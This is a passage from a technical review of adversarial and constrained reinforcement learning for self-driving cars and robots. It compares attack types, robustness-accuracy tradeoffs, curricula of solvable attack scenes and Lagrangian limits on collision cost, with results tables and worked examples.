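| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | – | 4.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | – | 42.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

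Car-Run shows the effect most clearly. A run lasts 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means the robot was breaking a rule almost throughout, while its reward rose by 11%. The attack that lowered the reward slowed the robot and caused no violations. The attack that changed the robot's actions most also caused none, although random noise of the same size raised the cost to 17. Many of the largest changes in action were apparently harmless, such as slowing down.

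The size of the effect depends on the training algorithm and the robot. Policies from two other constrained algorithms, FOCOPS and CVPO, went from almost no cost in Car-Run to 27 and 23 under the maximum-cost attack, far less than 184 but still well over the limit. With the drone, changing the action was itself dangerous, and in Drone-Circle it did more damage than either of the new attacks, so the experiments do not establish that raising the reward is always the most dangerous strategy. They do show that resistance to attacks on the return can be worthless as evidence of safety, since the Car-Run policy would have looked perfectly safe if tested only with the reward-minimising attack.

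### The worst adversary may go undiscovered

In four of the six tasks above, the attack meant to maximise cost caused clearly less cost than another attack within the same limits, so the search must have missed the worst disturbances. Liu and colleagues point out that their attacks depend heavily on how accurately the networks have learned Q_r and Q_c. A gradient search can also stop before it reaches the worst disturbance.

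For any adversary that a search finds,

C(π, ν_found) ≤ maximum over ν of C(π, ν)

so the measured cost is a lower bound on the true danger. A policy that meets the cost limit against the true maximum-cost attacker does meet it against every attacker of the same size, as Liu and colleagues prove. That guarantee does not carry over to the approximate attacker in an actual training run.

Fan and colleagues tested DARRL, an earlier method for robust driving that trains policies against an adversary looking for the disturbance most likely to cause a collision at a single step. In clean conditions, its policies collided in 1.5% of drives. Against an adversary that had learned to plan its disturbances over several steps, they collided in 43% of drives at ε = 0.03 and 32% at ε = 0.05. Small errors in acceleration, each harmless by itself, can add up until the car enters the intersection at the wrong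 moment.

The larger disturbances caused fewer collisions, which is odd because an adversary with a limit of 0.05 can do everything that one with a limit of 0.03 can. The true worst-case collision rate of a given policy therefore cannot fall as the limit rises. Perhaps the policies in the two tests differed, or the results were noisy, since the standard deviation at 0.03 was 23 percentage points. Otherwise, the stronger adversary failed to find attacks that the weaker one found.

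Checking that a policy's actions hardly change does not replace finding the worst attack. Of the ordinary and constrained methods that Fan and colleagues tested, TD3 had the steadiest actions under small one-step disturbances, but the planning adversary raised its collision rate from 22% in clean conditions to 45% at ε = 0.03 and 77% at ε = 0.05.

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) contrasts gradient search, which is fast but gives no true worst-case guarantee, with methods that calculate an upper bound on the error. One of these methods, interval bound propagation, replaces each input with the range of values it could take, then calculates, layer by layer, the range that each intermediate number in the network could reach. The final range includes every output that an allowed disturbance could produce, but usually some impossible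 outputs as well.

Suppose one layer of a network computes 20g and 15g from the scaled gap g, and the next layer subtracts the second number from the first to give an acceleration of 5g. If g is 0.5 and ε is 0.03, the acceleration must lie between 2.35 and 2.65 metres per second squared. The interval method does not account for both numbers depending on the same gap. It bounds the first between 9.4 and 10.6 and the second between 7.05 and 7.95, so it bounds their difference between 1.45 and 3.55, a range seven times too wide. Such overestimates can grow from layer to layer, and Lechner and colleagues name large networks as the main difficulty for these methods.

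A bound on the acceleration at one step is also some way from a bound on collisions, which depend on the rest of the drive and on the other cars. Liu and colleagues prove a bound that does cover the whole drive. If a policy meets the cost limit d without an attack and no step costs more than 1, then

cost under attack ≤ d + 2Lε · ( 1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)² ) · ( q + γ/(1−γ) )

L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, and q is the highest probability, over all situations, of entering an unsafe state in one step. The formula shows that a policy is harder to attack when its actions are steady, the disturbances are small and it stays far from danger. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, ε = 0.05 and L = 1, an attack can shift at most 5% of the action probability at each step. The bound is then more than 160,000, although the discounted cost of a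 drive can never exceed 200, with or without an attack. The guarantee is true, but it is too loose to be useful unless the policy's actions hardly depend on what it observes.

A designer can search for the worst case, which may underestimate the danger, or calculate an upper bound, which may grossly overestimate it. When the two results are close, the designer knows roughly how bad the worst case is. For a large driving network and a whole drive through traffic, the results are usually far apart.

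### Disturbances that training left out

Even an exact worst-case score covers only the disturbances the adversary is allowed to make. Suppose the observation gives distances as fractions of 200 metres, with 1 meaning that no car is in range. An oncoming car 20 metres away then appears as 0.1. If the detection software misses the car, the value jumps to 1, a change 18 times the limit when ε is 0.05. A policy could withstand every permitted disturbance and still turn left in front of a car that the software had missed.

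Limits on timing leave similar gaps. Wei and colleagues give their adversary two inputs, the number of disturbances it has left and the action the policy would take on the true observation, so it can save its five disturbances for the moments when they matter most. Training against it is demanding practice for brief faults but weaker preparation for a dirty sensor that gives wrong readings at all thirty steps. Traffic adversaries such as ADV-0 leave a different gap because they steer other vehicles and do not disturb the sensors.

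Lechner and colleagues present a theorem about a network that learns from labelled examples and must also keep its worst error within certain sets of inputs below a threshold. Under their assumptions, the network's average error outside those sets is at least as large as its average error inside them. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, one of which is that the total training error cannot fall below the same threshold. The theorem also does not cover reinforcement learning. It is best read as a warning that good behaviour inside the tested region does not guarantee good behaviour outside it.

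Removing the traffic adversary's limits would not help. *From Attacks to Curricula* notes that an adversary without limits tends to produce scenes in which no policy could avoid the collision. The worst-case return can then favour reckless driving. If every policy is bound to crash at step 25, a car with a steady speed v earns 25 × v/15 − 1, so the policy that crashes at the full 15 metres per second scores highest. A larger fixed penalty would not change the ranking, since every policy receives it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* describes a penalty that grows with the speed of impact, which would at least give the policy an incentive to brake.

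## What goes wrong when the adversary is too strong or too narrow

Adversarial training can leave a policy worse at ordinary driving than one trained without an adversary. This can happen when the adversary is too strong for the policy to learn to handle, or when its attacks are so similar to one another that the policy learns to handle little else.

### An adversary that always pushes as hard as it can

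Ma and colleagues compared four kinds of adversarial training on the empty three-lane road described earlier. Two used the alternating loop of Pinto and colleagues, and two used neural fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against its opponent's average behaviour so far instead of the opponent's latest version. Each method had a zero-sum version and one with the cooperative bonus for restraint. The baseline policy trained without an adversary.

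The improvement over ordinary training that they report comes from only one of the four, self-play with the bonus. Most of the others were both less safe and less efficient than the baseline. Each policy drove 500 test runs under several kinds of difficulty:

- Under random disturbances with frequent extreme values, the self-play policy with the bonus never left the road. The baseline did nearly as well on safety, although its score for efficient driving fell faster.
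- Against a new adversary that trained specifically to defeat the finished policy, the self-play policy again stayed on the road in every run. The baseline started well but deteriorated quickly as the adversary improved.
- With steering that could turn by at most 4.5 degrees every 0.05 seconds, as a rough model of the real test vehicle, all four adversarial methods scored below the baseline on efficiency, and many left the road more often. Self-play with the bonus was safer than the baseline and only slightly less efficient.
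- A test that moved the car's axles gave much the same result as the steering test.

Ma and colleagues observed three kinds of failure in the zero-sum versions. Some policies became so cautious that they drove badly. Others failed early in training, while they were still weak, and settled permanently into a poor way of driving. Still others overfitted to an adversary that applied the maximum disturbance all the time. For example, if an adversary always pushes the steering 4 degrees to the left, a policy can learn to steer 4 degrees further to the right, which takes the car off course as soon as the push weakens.

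The bonus addresses these failures by letting the adversary hold back while the policy is weak. Its size also changes which outcome gives the adversary the most reward. A car that drives perfectly earns about 3.5 points per step, and it loses 5 points and ends the drive if it leaves the road. A zero-sum adversary therefore loses up to 3.5 points for every step of good driving, and can stop the losses and gain 5 points by forcing the car off the road. The bonus adds up to 6 points per step, so an adversary that holds back earns at least 2.5 points per step however well the car drives. Forcing the car off the road earns the adversary at most 11 points and ends the drive. Without discounting, that is less than it would earn by holding back whenever more than a quarter of a second of the drive remains. The adversary earns more by keeping the car on the road and making it drive badly, which gives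 the policy long stretches of practice at recovering.

The alternating loop performed poorly even with the bonus. Ma and colleagues suggest that averaging the opponent's past behaviour made both sides change more smoothly. Some of the poor results may also have occurred because the adversarially trained policies had less data to learn from. To keep training times similar, the adversarial methods used batches of 400 samples, while the baseline used 4,000.

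### What strict robustness requirements cost

Lechner and colleagues found a similar loss in a physical robot, a four-wheeled carrier that follows a person from about one metre away. One neural network detects gestures in camera images that tell the robot to start or stop following. A second network takes 541 distances from a laser scanner and outputs one of seven commands, such as "stay" or "left forward". Both networks learned from labelled examples, without a reward.

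The researchers trained the gesture network on images in which an attack could change each colour value by up to ε steps on a scale of 0 to 255. They used a stricter method for the network that handles following. They required it never to output a forward command when the scanner showed an obstacle within 20 centimetres, and used interval bound propagation to prove that it met this requirement for every scan in a defined set. At level 1, the set contains scans in which at least three neighbouring laser rays detect an obstacle that close. At level 2 a single ray is enough, and level 3 also covers scans with more open space around that ray.

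They then tested every network in seven standard scenarios, including a narrow hallway and a route around boxes.

| Network | Requirement in training | Accuracy on new examples | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | none | 98.4% | 2 errors |
| Gestures | ε = 1 | 92.8% | 2 errors |
| Gestures | ε = 2 | 71.9% | 18 errors |
| Following | none | 84.7% | passed 7 of 7 |
| Following | level 1 | 76.8% | passed 5 of 7 |
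| Following | level 2 | 73.4% | passed 4 of 7 |
| Following | level 3 | 53.2% | passed 0 of 7 |

Training the gesture network to withstand a change of two colour steps, which a human can't see, produced nine times as many errors. Of the four networks trained to follow a target, the only one that passed every scenario was also the only one that an attack could trick into driving forward with a large object 10 centimetres in front of it. The other three were provably immune to that attack but followed less well. None of the seven scenarios included an attack, so the robot tests measure how much the protection reduces normal performance but not how much it helps under attack.

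Lechner and colleagues sort errors into three types. A transient error is a wrong output for one input when the outputs for all nearby inputs are correct. A systematic error affects every input. With a conditional error, the average error is above a chosen threshold within a particular set of situations and below it elsewhere.

The errors of the network trained to follow were conditional. The stricter networks also failed in every scenario where the level 1 network failed, and the level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while moving forward, close to the situations in which the requirement forbids forward movement. A designer could at least predict where such errors will occur. The gesture errors at ε = 2 were spread over all seven scenarios, which Lechner and colleagues take as a sign that they were transient. This is only indirect evidence, since they did not check whether the network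 got nearly identical images right.

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) followed up with *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, which examined whether newer techniques had removed the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. They trained 456 models, using larger networks, vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother internal functions, different training settings, and a training method that also disturbs the network's parameters.

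One of the three tasks was driving. A network predicted the curvature of the road ahead from camera images and used it to steer in a simulator built from real recordings. The networks had learned from a human driver's data in summer and winter. Each model drove 100 test runs in each of four conditions (summer, winter, autumn and night), and leaving the road counted as a crash. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without crashing. Larger networks and vision transformers tolerated adversarial training better than the original network did, but no model trained against large disturbances could drive safely. None of the adversarially trained models coped in autumn or at night, which were missing from the training data. Adversarial training was meant to make the models robust, but it made them less able to handle a natural change in the images.

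The gesture task gave a more favourable result. The table compares two networks' accuracy on ordinary and attacked images, measured on separate sets. The attacks and the adversarial training used ε = 8, and the large transformer's adversarial training also perturbed its parameters.

| Network | Training | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, the original network | ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
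| ResNet50 | adversarial | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| Large vision transformer | ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer | adversarial | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Adversarial training made the large transformer much more robust without reducing its accuracy. It was still less accurate than the best ordinary network, a smaller transformer that reached 94.1%, and fell just short of the 90% that the researchers consider necessary for the robot. They conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. That conclusion fits the driving results but is too harsh for this network, and the researchers expect that larger transformers with better training methods may close the gap.

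Making the network larger helped much less when it had to have a proven guarantee. At level 2, giving a following network 16 times as many parameters improved it from 76.3% to 78.5%. No network with a proven guarantee reached 80%, the researchers' minimum for acceptable behaviour on the robot, while the largest network with ordinary training reached 85.2%.

### A few disturbances at critical moments

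The same kind of loss can appear in policies that learn from rewards. In the left-turn experiment of Wei and colleagues, DARRL, which trains against disturbances at every step, collided in 18.33% of clean drives, far more than the 1.5% that Fan and colleagues measured. Policies trained with plain PPO never collided. Wei and colleagues argue that constant disturbances leave the policy too little undisturbed experience to learn normal driving. But DARRL's adversary may account for only part of its collisions, because two ordinary algorithms in the same experiment, SAC and TD3, also collided in 11% and 13% of clean drives, with large differences between training runs.

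Their alternative, CARRL, relies on the budget of five disturbances per drive. When the adversary spends one, it also picks the acceleration u that it wants the car to take, such as full throttle when an oncoming car is close. A gradient search of 50 small steps then looks for the false observation that brings the policy's output nearest to u:

minimise over δ: ( u − π(o + δ) )², with |δ| ≤ ε

The adversary earns a reward only for collisions. Its choice of u has an effect only at steps where it attacks, so CARRL uses only those steps to update that choice.

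A small budget gives the policy few disturbances to learn from. In a full 30-step drive, the adversary disturbs at most one step in six. CARRL stores disturbed and undisturbed steps separately and draws half of every training batch from each store. Like He and colleagues, it also applies a policy-consistency constraint, which here caps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence at 0.1. The average covers only disturbed steps. If it covered all steps, the undisturbed ones would each contribute zero, and with one step in six disturbed, a policy could meet the cap with a divergence of 0.6 at every disturbed step.

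The table gives the percentage of test drives that ended in a collision, with the average speed in clean conditions. The SAC-Lag and FNI methods include safety constraints but no adversary.

| Method | Clean | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Clean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 82.17 | 87.33 | 90.00 | 12.97 |
| SAC | 10.83 | 56.67 | 87.00 | 90.83 | 12.81 |
| TD3 | 12.67 | 57.67 | 82.50 | 89.50 | 12.76 |
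| SAC-Lag | 3.67 | 31.83 | 50.50 | 61.33 | 12.68 |
| FNI | 0.00 | 56.33 | 76.67 | 87.33 | 12.62 |
| DARRL | 18.33 | 51.83 | 57.83 | 65.17 | 12.73 |
| CARRL | 0.00 | 3.67 | 4.40 | 38.67 | 10.98 |

CARRL had no collisions in clean conditions and by far the fewest under attack, and its results varied little between training runs. But its collision rate rose sharply under stronger attacks, from 4.40% at ε = 0.05 to 38.67% at ε = 0.07. Wei and colleagues report a reduction in collisions of at least 22.66%, which is the percentage-point gap between CARRL and SAC-Lag at ε = 0.07. In relative terms, CARRL had 37% fewer collisions than SAC-Lag at ε = 0.07 and 88% fewer at ε = 0.03.

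Some of this safety may come from driving slowly. CARRL's average speed was 15% below PPO's. At the experiment's maximum braking of 7.6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 7.9 metres to stop from CARRL's average speed and 11.1 metres from PPO's. The comparison did not include an ordinary policy held to 11 metres per second, which would have shown how much of the difference comes from speed alone. Unlike the other methods, CARRL had also trained against the kind of adversary used in the tests.

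Wei and colleagues also removed the budget, so that the adversary could attack at every step, and compared CARRL with a version of itself trained against this unlimited adversary. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83 points lower, but its success rate, the share of drives that completed the turn without a collision, was also 6.5 points lower. The share of drives that ended with the car still short of its destination must therefore have been about 33 points higher. Under constant attack, CARRL's policies apparently hesitated where the others crashed, which is safer but still leaves the drive unfinished.

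### Why an unavoidable crash teaches nothing

An adversary in traffic can be so strong that no policy can avoid a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second when a stationary vehicle appears in its lane, and the car cannot steer around it. Braking at 7.6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 9.5 metres to stop. Immediate braking therefore prevents a crash if the gap is 12 metres, but nothing the car does can prevent one if the gap is 6 metres.

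Let p be the probability that the policy brakes. The expected return J, and the rate at which it changes with p, are

J = p · R_brake + (1 − p) · R_continue

dJ/dp = R_brake − R_continue

Suppose a crash scores −100 and a safe stop scores 0. With a gap of 12 metres, braking prevents the crash and scores 0 − (−100) = 100 more than not braking, so training strongly reinforces braking. With a gap of 6 metres, the car crashes even if it brakes, and the difference is −100 − (−100) = 0. Every policy gets the same score, so the crash provides no information about what the car should have done.

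Such crashes can also slow learning, because training estimates dJ/dp from a limited number of drives. If the policy happens to brake in a scene where a crash is unavoidable, it still receives −100, and the next update may make braking less likely. These errors cancel out over many drives, but the policy needs more drives to learn the same behavior.

Like an overly heavy collision penalty, they can also teach a policy not to drive at all. Suppose a completed left turn scores 20, a crash scores −100 and waiting forever scores 0. If the adversary causes an unavoidable crash in a share u of attempted turns and all the others succeed, attempting the turn is worthwhile only when

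20(1 − u) > 100u

This fails once u exceeds one in six. Beyond that point the best policy is to wait forever, however good it is at avoiding preventable crashes. *From Attacks to Curricula* (June 2026) describes the missing learning signal and the overcautious driving as the main weakness of adversaries that only seek collisions.

Near misses are more useful than impossible scenes because the car escaped, but a slightly different action might have ended in a crash. *Self driving cars near miss driving data can expedite AV algorithm training* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2026) reports that training on simulated data that combined near misses with crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at the university's Mcity track. Such evidence from outside a simulator is rare, but a test track is still a controlled setting, and a relative improvement doesn't show how many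 failures remain.

### Keeping the adversary within limits

One way to restrain hostile traffic is to make it obey the rules of the road. *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains "red-team" vehicles in the SUMO simulator to disrupt a self-driving car when the vehicle ahead brakes hard. Before each move, a filter removes any of the 23 possible actions that would break traffic rules or cause a deliberate collision, and the attackers choose from the rest.

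The self-driving policy collided in 5% of drives when the lead vehicle simply braked. One red-team vehicle raised the rate to 75%, and several working together raised it to 85%. A second constraint made the attackers more dangerous by penalizing passivity, such as failing to respond when the self-driving car changes lanes or leaving it plenty of time before a possible collision. Without that penalty, but with the filter still in place, the rates were 52% for one attacker and 70% for several.

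The experiment shows that traffic can defeat a policy while staying within a set of rules. Chen, Wang and colleagues did not check which collisions were avoidable, so we don't know whether the policy could have done better. One vehicle can legally brake in front of a car while another legally blocks the next lane, which may leave the car no way to avoid a collision. The self-driving policy also stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment did not test whether training against these attackers would have helped.

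A limit on avoidability has to consider the car's options as well as the attacker's behaviour. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, define the limit as

V(s) = minimum over π: [ maximum over t of h(sₜ) ], starting from situation s

where h is −1 when every other vehicle is farther away than a set distance and a positive number when one is closer. The maximum picks out the worst moment of the drive, and the minimum picks the policy for which that moment is least bad. If V(s) is zero or less, at least one policy can keep its distance from then on. If V(s) is positive, none can. The situations of the first kind make up the car's largest feasible region. In the example above, with a required distance of zero, a stationary vehicle 12 metres ahead is inside the region at 12 metres per second but outside it at 15, where the car needs 14.8 metres to stop.

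The attacking vehicle in FREA earns its reward only when the car is inside the region and will remain there at the next step. Otherwise, training pushes the attacker to reduce the danger. The ideal attack therefore puts the car in as much danger as it can survive.

Nobody can calculate V exactly for real traffic, so a neural network estimates it from recorded drives, both safe and unsafe. The recordings come from several driving algorithms because drives from one algorithm would show only the escapes it can perform. In the CARLA driving simulator, FREA produced more near misses than normal traffic and fewer unavoidable collisions than an attacker without the limit. The unlimited attacker still produced the most dangerous scenes overall. Chen, Lei and colleagues use these scenes to test driving policies, not to train them. Errors in the estimate of V can cause the limit to allow an impossible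 scene or exclude a difficult but useful one.

AlignADV, the method in *From Attacks to Curricula*, brings a similar limit into training. It uses the same simulator, the same kind of recorded scenes and the same path generator as ADV-0, but teaches the generator to prefer attacks that a driver can survive. The formal objective is

minimise over ψ: E[ J(π, scene) ], subject to: [ maximum over all policies π′ of J(π′, scene) ] ≥ a safety threshold

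where ψ stands for the generator's parameters and π is the policy in training. The scene must be bad for the current policy, but some policy must be able to handle it.

It isn't feasible to test every possible policy, so a single rule-based expert stands in for all of them. The expert knows exactly where every other vehicle will go. It drives through each generated scene, and the scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. The generator then learns from pairs of paths, one solvable and one not. If the expert fails on every path in a scene, the preferred path is the one on which it gets further.

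This training reduced the number of unsolvable scenes from 606 to 20, or from about 4% of those generated to 0.1%. The remaining scenes were just as close to collision, with an average shortest time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after. Even a 4% rate matters because it means an average scene has more than one unsolvable path among its 32 candidates, and an attacker that picks the candidate most likely to cause a collision will tend to choose those paths.

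AlignADV also selects the policy's training scenes. Every 25,000 training steps, a second network predicts the probability q that the current policy will succeed in each scene, using the policy's actions in 149 standard situations as a description of how it currently drives. The chance of selecting a scene is proportional to 1 − q, so a scene with a predicted success rate of 10% is selected nine times as often as one with 90%. This rule depends on the limit on the generator. Without that limit, impossible scenes, which have a success rate of zero, would get the highest priority for as long as they stayed in the collection.

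The main experiment tested policies on 98 recorded scenes, with and without attacks. CAT is the earlier method that looks for the likeliest collision.

| Scenes in training | How training selects them | Crashes in ordinary traffic | Crashes under attack | Steps until ordinary crash rate is below 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | at random | 18.65% | 40.31% | not reached |
| CAT's attacks | at random | 15.95% | 35.77% | 950,002 |
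| Solvable attacks | at random | 14.79% | 33.27% | 692,842 |
| Solvable attacks | fixed difficulty score | 14.70% | 35.50% | 876,497 |
| Solvable attacks | the policy's past results | 14.85% | 34.97% | 913,249 |
| Solvable attacks | predicted failure | 11.80% | 31.37% | 564,274 |

Removing unsolvable scenes lowered the crash rate by 1.2 points in ordinary traffic and 2.5 points under attack. The drop in ordinary traffic is smaller than the usual variation between training runs, so the clearer benefit is faster training, which reached the 16% mark in 27% fewer steps. Selecting scenes by predicted failure lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic by a further 3 points. The other two selection methods did no better than random selection there and slightly worse under attack, which suggests that tracking the policy's current weaknesses matters more than favouring difficult scenes in general.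 The predictions don't have to be very accurate to help. They were right 73% of the time overall and 88.5% of the time for the tenth of cases with the highest predicted risk of failure.

The stand-in expert makes the limit too strict in some scenes and too loose in others. It responds to danger by braking, or by accelerating away from a vehicle behind it, while its steering follows the lane. A scene that a driver could survive only by swerving may count as unsolvable, so the policy gets less practice at swerving. The expert also knows the future, so it can brake for a vehicle that has not yet begun to cut in. A policy that sees only the present may be unable to avoid a crash in the same scene, but AlignADV would still treat that crash as a weakness that more practice can fix.

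## Adding a limit on collision cost to adversarial training

Even when trained against well-chosen attacks, a policy can still learn to crash more often in order to drive faster if that earns a higher reward. A separate limit on collision cost prevents this. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, observe that most reinforcement learning for driving still counts safety as part of the reward. Their merging policy has a separate cost limit, adjusted to how much risk the user accepts, but they train it without an adversary.

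For the limit to hold under attack, the adversary has to appear in the constraint. In the notation used earlier, Liu and colleagues state the combined problem as

maximise over π: R(π, ν), subject to C(π, ν) ≤ d, for every allowed adversary ν

A policy qualifies only if its expected collision cost is at most d against every allowed adversary. With d set to 0.01, the fast policy that crashes in 20% of attacked drives does not qualify, however high its return. If every policy crashes too often under the strongest attack, the problem has no solution, and the designer must weaken the adversary or raise d.

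Training cannot cover every allowed adversary, so Liu and colleagues train against either the maximum-cost or the maximum-reward attack and measure both return and cost under that attack.

### How the multiplier enforces the limit

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a single score. The Lagrangian method therefore folds the constraint into the score:

L(π, λ) = R(π, ν) − λ · ( C(π, ν) − d )

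The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of each unit of collision cost. The policy tries to raise L, while the multiplier, which cannot go below zero, moves to lower it. As long as the cost exceeds d, a larger λ lowers L further, so eventually the policy can keep its score up only by meeting the limit. One round of Liu and colleagues' training has four steps:

1. Run the policy while the adversary disturbs its observations, and record the rewards and costs.
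2. Update the policy to raise R − λC. The term λd does not depend on the policy, so it drops out.
3. Update the multiplier.
4. Update the networks that predict future reward and cost, which the adversary uses to choose its attacks, and gradually increase ε as training proceeds.

Training starts with small disturbances because a strong adversary at the outset can stop the policy from exploring. In its basic form, the multiplier update in step 3 is

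λ ← max( 0, λ + α · (C − d) )

where α is a step size. Suppose the fast and slow policies from earlier are the only two available. Under the worst attack, the fast one has a return of 24.9 and crashes in 20% of drives, and the slow one has a return of 20 and never crashes. With d = 0.01, α = 50 and λ starting at zero, training goes as follows.

| Round | λ | Fast policy's score, 24.9 − 0.2λ | Slow policy's score | Better policy | Next λ |
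|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24.9 | 20 | fast | 0 + 50 × (0.20 − 0.01) = 9.5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 23.0 | 20 | fast | 9.5 + 9.5 = 19.0 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 21.1 | 20 | fast | 19.0 + 9.5 = 28.5 |
| 4 | 28.5 | 19.2 | 20 | slow | 28.5 + 50 × (0 − 0.01) = 28.0 |

The two policies score equally when λ is about 24.7. Adding the penalty of 1 already in the reward gives 25.7, the fixed collision penalty the earlier formula requires for a crash rate of 20%. Training sets λ from the measured crash rate, so the designer doesn't have to guess the penalty.

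After round 4, λ falls by 0.5 per round until it drops below 24.7 and the fast policy becomes the better choice again. One fast round raises λ to 34, and 19 slow rounds bring it back down. The crash rate averages exactly 1% over this cycle, but no single round has that rate. If training stops on a fast round, the finished policy crashes in one attacked drive out of five. A neural network can adjust its speed gradually, so real swings are usually milder. Liu and colleagues also damp the swings with a variant in which λ responds to how quickly the cost is changing.

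### What published methods actually limit

Many methods described as constrained or robust set no limit on collisions and use only a policy-consistency constraint, which limits how much the policy's action changes when its observations are disturbed. A policy that always accelerates at full throttle satisfies this constraint perfectly, because its action never changes, but it will drive into oncoming traffic. A consistent policy is safe only if its actions are safe when its observations are undisturbed.

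Xiangkun He of Nanyang Technological University is the first author of four of these methods, which differ in whether they limit collision cost. The lane-change method of He and colleagues has only one constraint, a cap on how much the probabilities of the three manoeuvres may change. *Robust Multiagent Reinforcement Learning toward Coordinated Decision-Making of Automated Vehicles* (He, Chen and Lv, 2023) divides the driving of one car between two policies, one for speed and one for lane changes, and caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each. The disturbance is random Gaussian noise, not chosen by an adversary. In three simulated motorway scenarios with noise, the paper reports an average improvement in safety of about 81% over the methods compared. Consistency can evidently help a great deal against random errors, even without a constraint on collisions.

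*Robust Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Highway On-Ramps* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2022) adds a second limit, on how much an attack may change the policy's action-value, the return it expects after an action. A disturbance that steers the car towards a crash should lower that value, so the limit responds to some dangers that a comparison of actions would miss. But the return also reflects things other than safety, and the limit applies only to the difference between the attacked and unattacked values. If the policy already drives badly without an attack, both values can be low and still satisfy the limit.

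In *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations*, He, Huang and Lv (2024) tested the fourth method, DARRL, in highway, on-ramp and intersection traffic. DARRL limits both the change in the policy and the safety cost under attack, so it comes closest of the four to the combined problem, although its adversary considers only one step at a time.

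Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, work with several cars that share information and use the same policy at intersections in the CARLA simulator. They define the risk between two cars by assuming that both keep their current speed and heading. Each car then occupies the area where their paths cross for some interval of time, and

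risk = (time when both cars are in the area) / (time from the first arrival to the last departure)

If one car would be there from second 2 to second 4 and the other from second 3 to second 5, the risk is 1/3. With two other cars, each posing a risk of 1/3, the total is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. A network learns to predict long-term safety h from these risks, and a constraint limits how fast h may fall:

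(rate of change of h) + ω · (h − e) ≥ 0

Here e is the lowest acceptable value of h, and ω is a positive constant. With ω = 1 per second, h = 9 and e = 7, h may fall by at most 2 per second, and the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h approaches 7. The network calculates h from undisturbed observations, so this constraint applies to the true situation. To handle the attack, Wang and colleagues penalize the change in the policy's actions. Their other formal constraint caps the size of the disturbance, which restricts the attacker rather than the car.

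In February 2026, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, took a different route and limited the worst-case cost without training an adversary to cause it. For each situation s, their method calculates a set Ω(s) that contains every action an allowed disturbance could induce. It finds this set with mathematical bounds on the network's output, much as interval bound propagation does. A second network learns the worst-case cost

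Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · E[ maximum over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next situation. The estimate is the cost of the present step plus the discounted cost of taking the most dangerous inducible action at every later step. The published formula for training this network has a minimum in place of the maximum, which would estimate the best case instead. That is probably a misprint.

TCRL also has two constraints on the reward. One limits the correlation between rewards at nearby steps, and the other limits how abruptly the spread of recent rewards changes. Xu and colleagues use them to try to make the rewards hard for an attacker to predict, and neither refers to safety.

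The table also includes IGCARL, the method that Fan and colleagues developed in their left-turn experiment.

| Method | Limits the change in action? | Limits a safety cost? | Disturbance in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes, 2022 | yes | no | worst found by a search |
| Speed and lane changes, 2023 | yes | no | random noise |
| On-ramp merging, 2022 | yes, and the change in expected return | no | gradient attack, plus a trained adversary that disturbs the environment |
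| DARRL, 2024 | yes | yes, under attack | search for collisions, one step at a time |
| Cooperating cars, 2025 | through a penalty | predicted risk, from true observations | gradient attack on throttle and steering |
| IGCARL, 2025 | yes | predicted risk, from true observations | adversary trained to cause collisions |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | no | yes, under attack | maximum-cost or maximum-reward attack |
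| TCRL, 2026 | no | yes, estimated worst case | calculated bounds on the policy's actions |

### Limiting the cost works better than limiting the change

Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of constraint on their simulated robots. Every policy had a cost limit of 5 per run. The first group of policies trained with no adversary. The second also trained on undisturbed runs, but with a penalty for changing its actions when an attack altered an observation. The third and fourth trained on runs under attack, so the limit applied to the cost under attack. The table gives the higher of each policy's average costs under the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks.

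| Task | No adversary | Consistency penalty | Cost limit under maximum-cost attack | Cost limit under maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.1 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 79.0 | 52.4 | 13.5 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 120.7 | 122.7 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 89.2 | 126.3 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 24.1 | 72.8 | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 80.6 | 82.2 | 9.0 | 5.7 |

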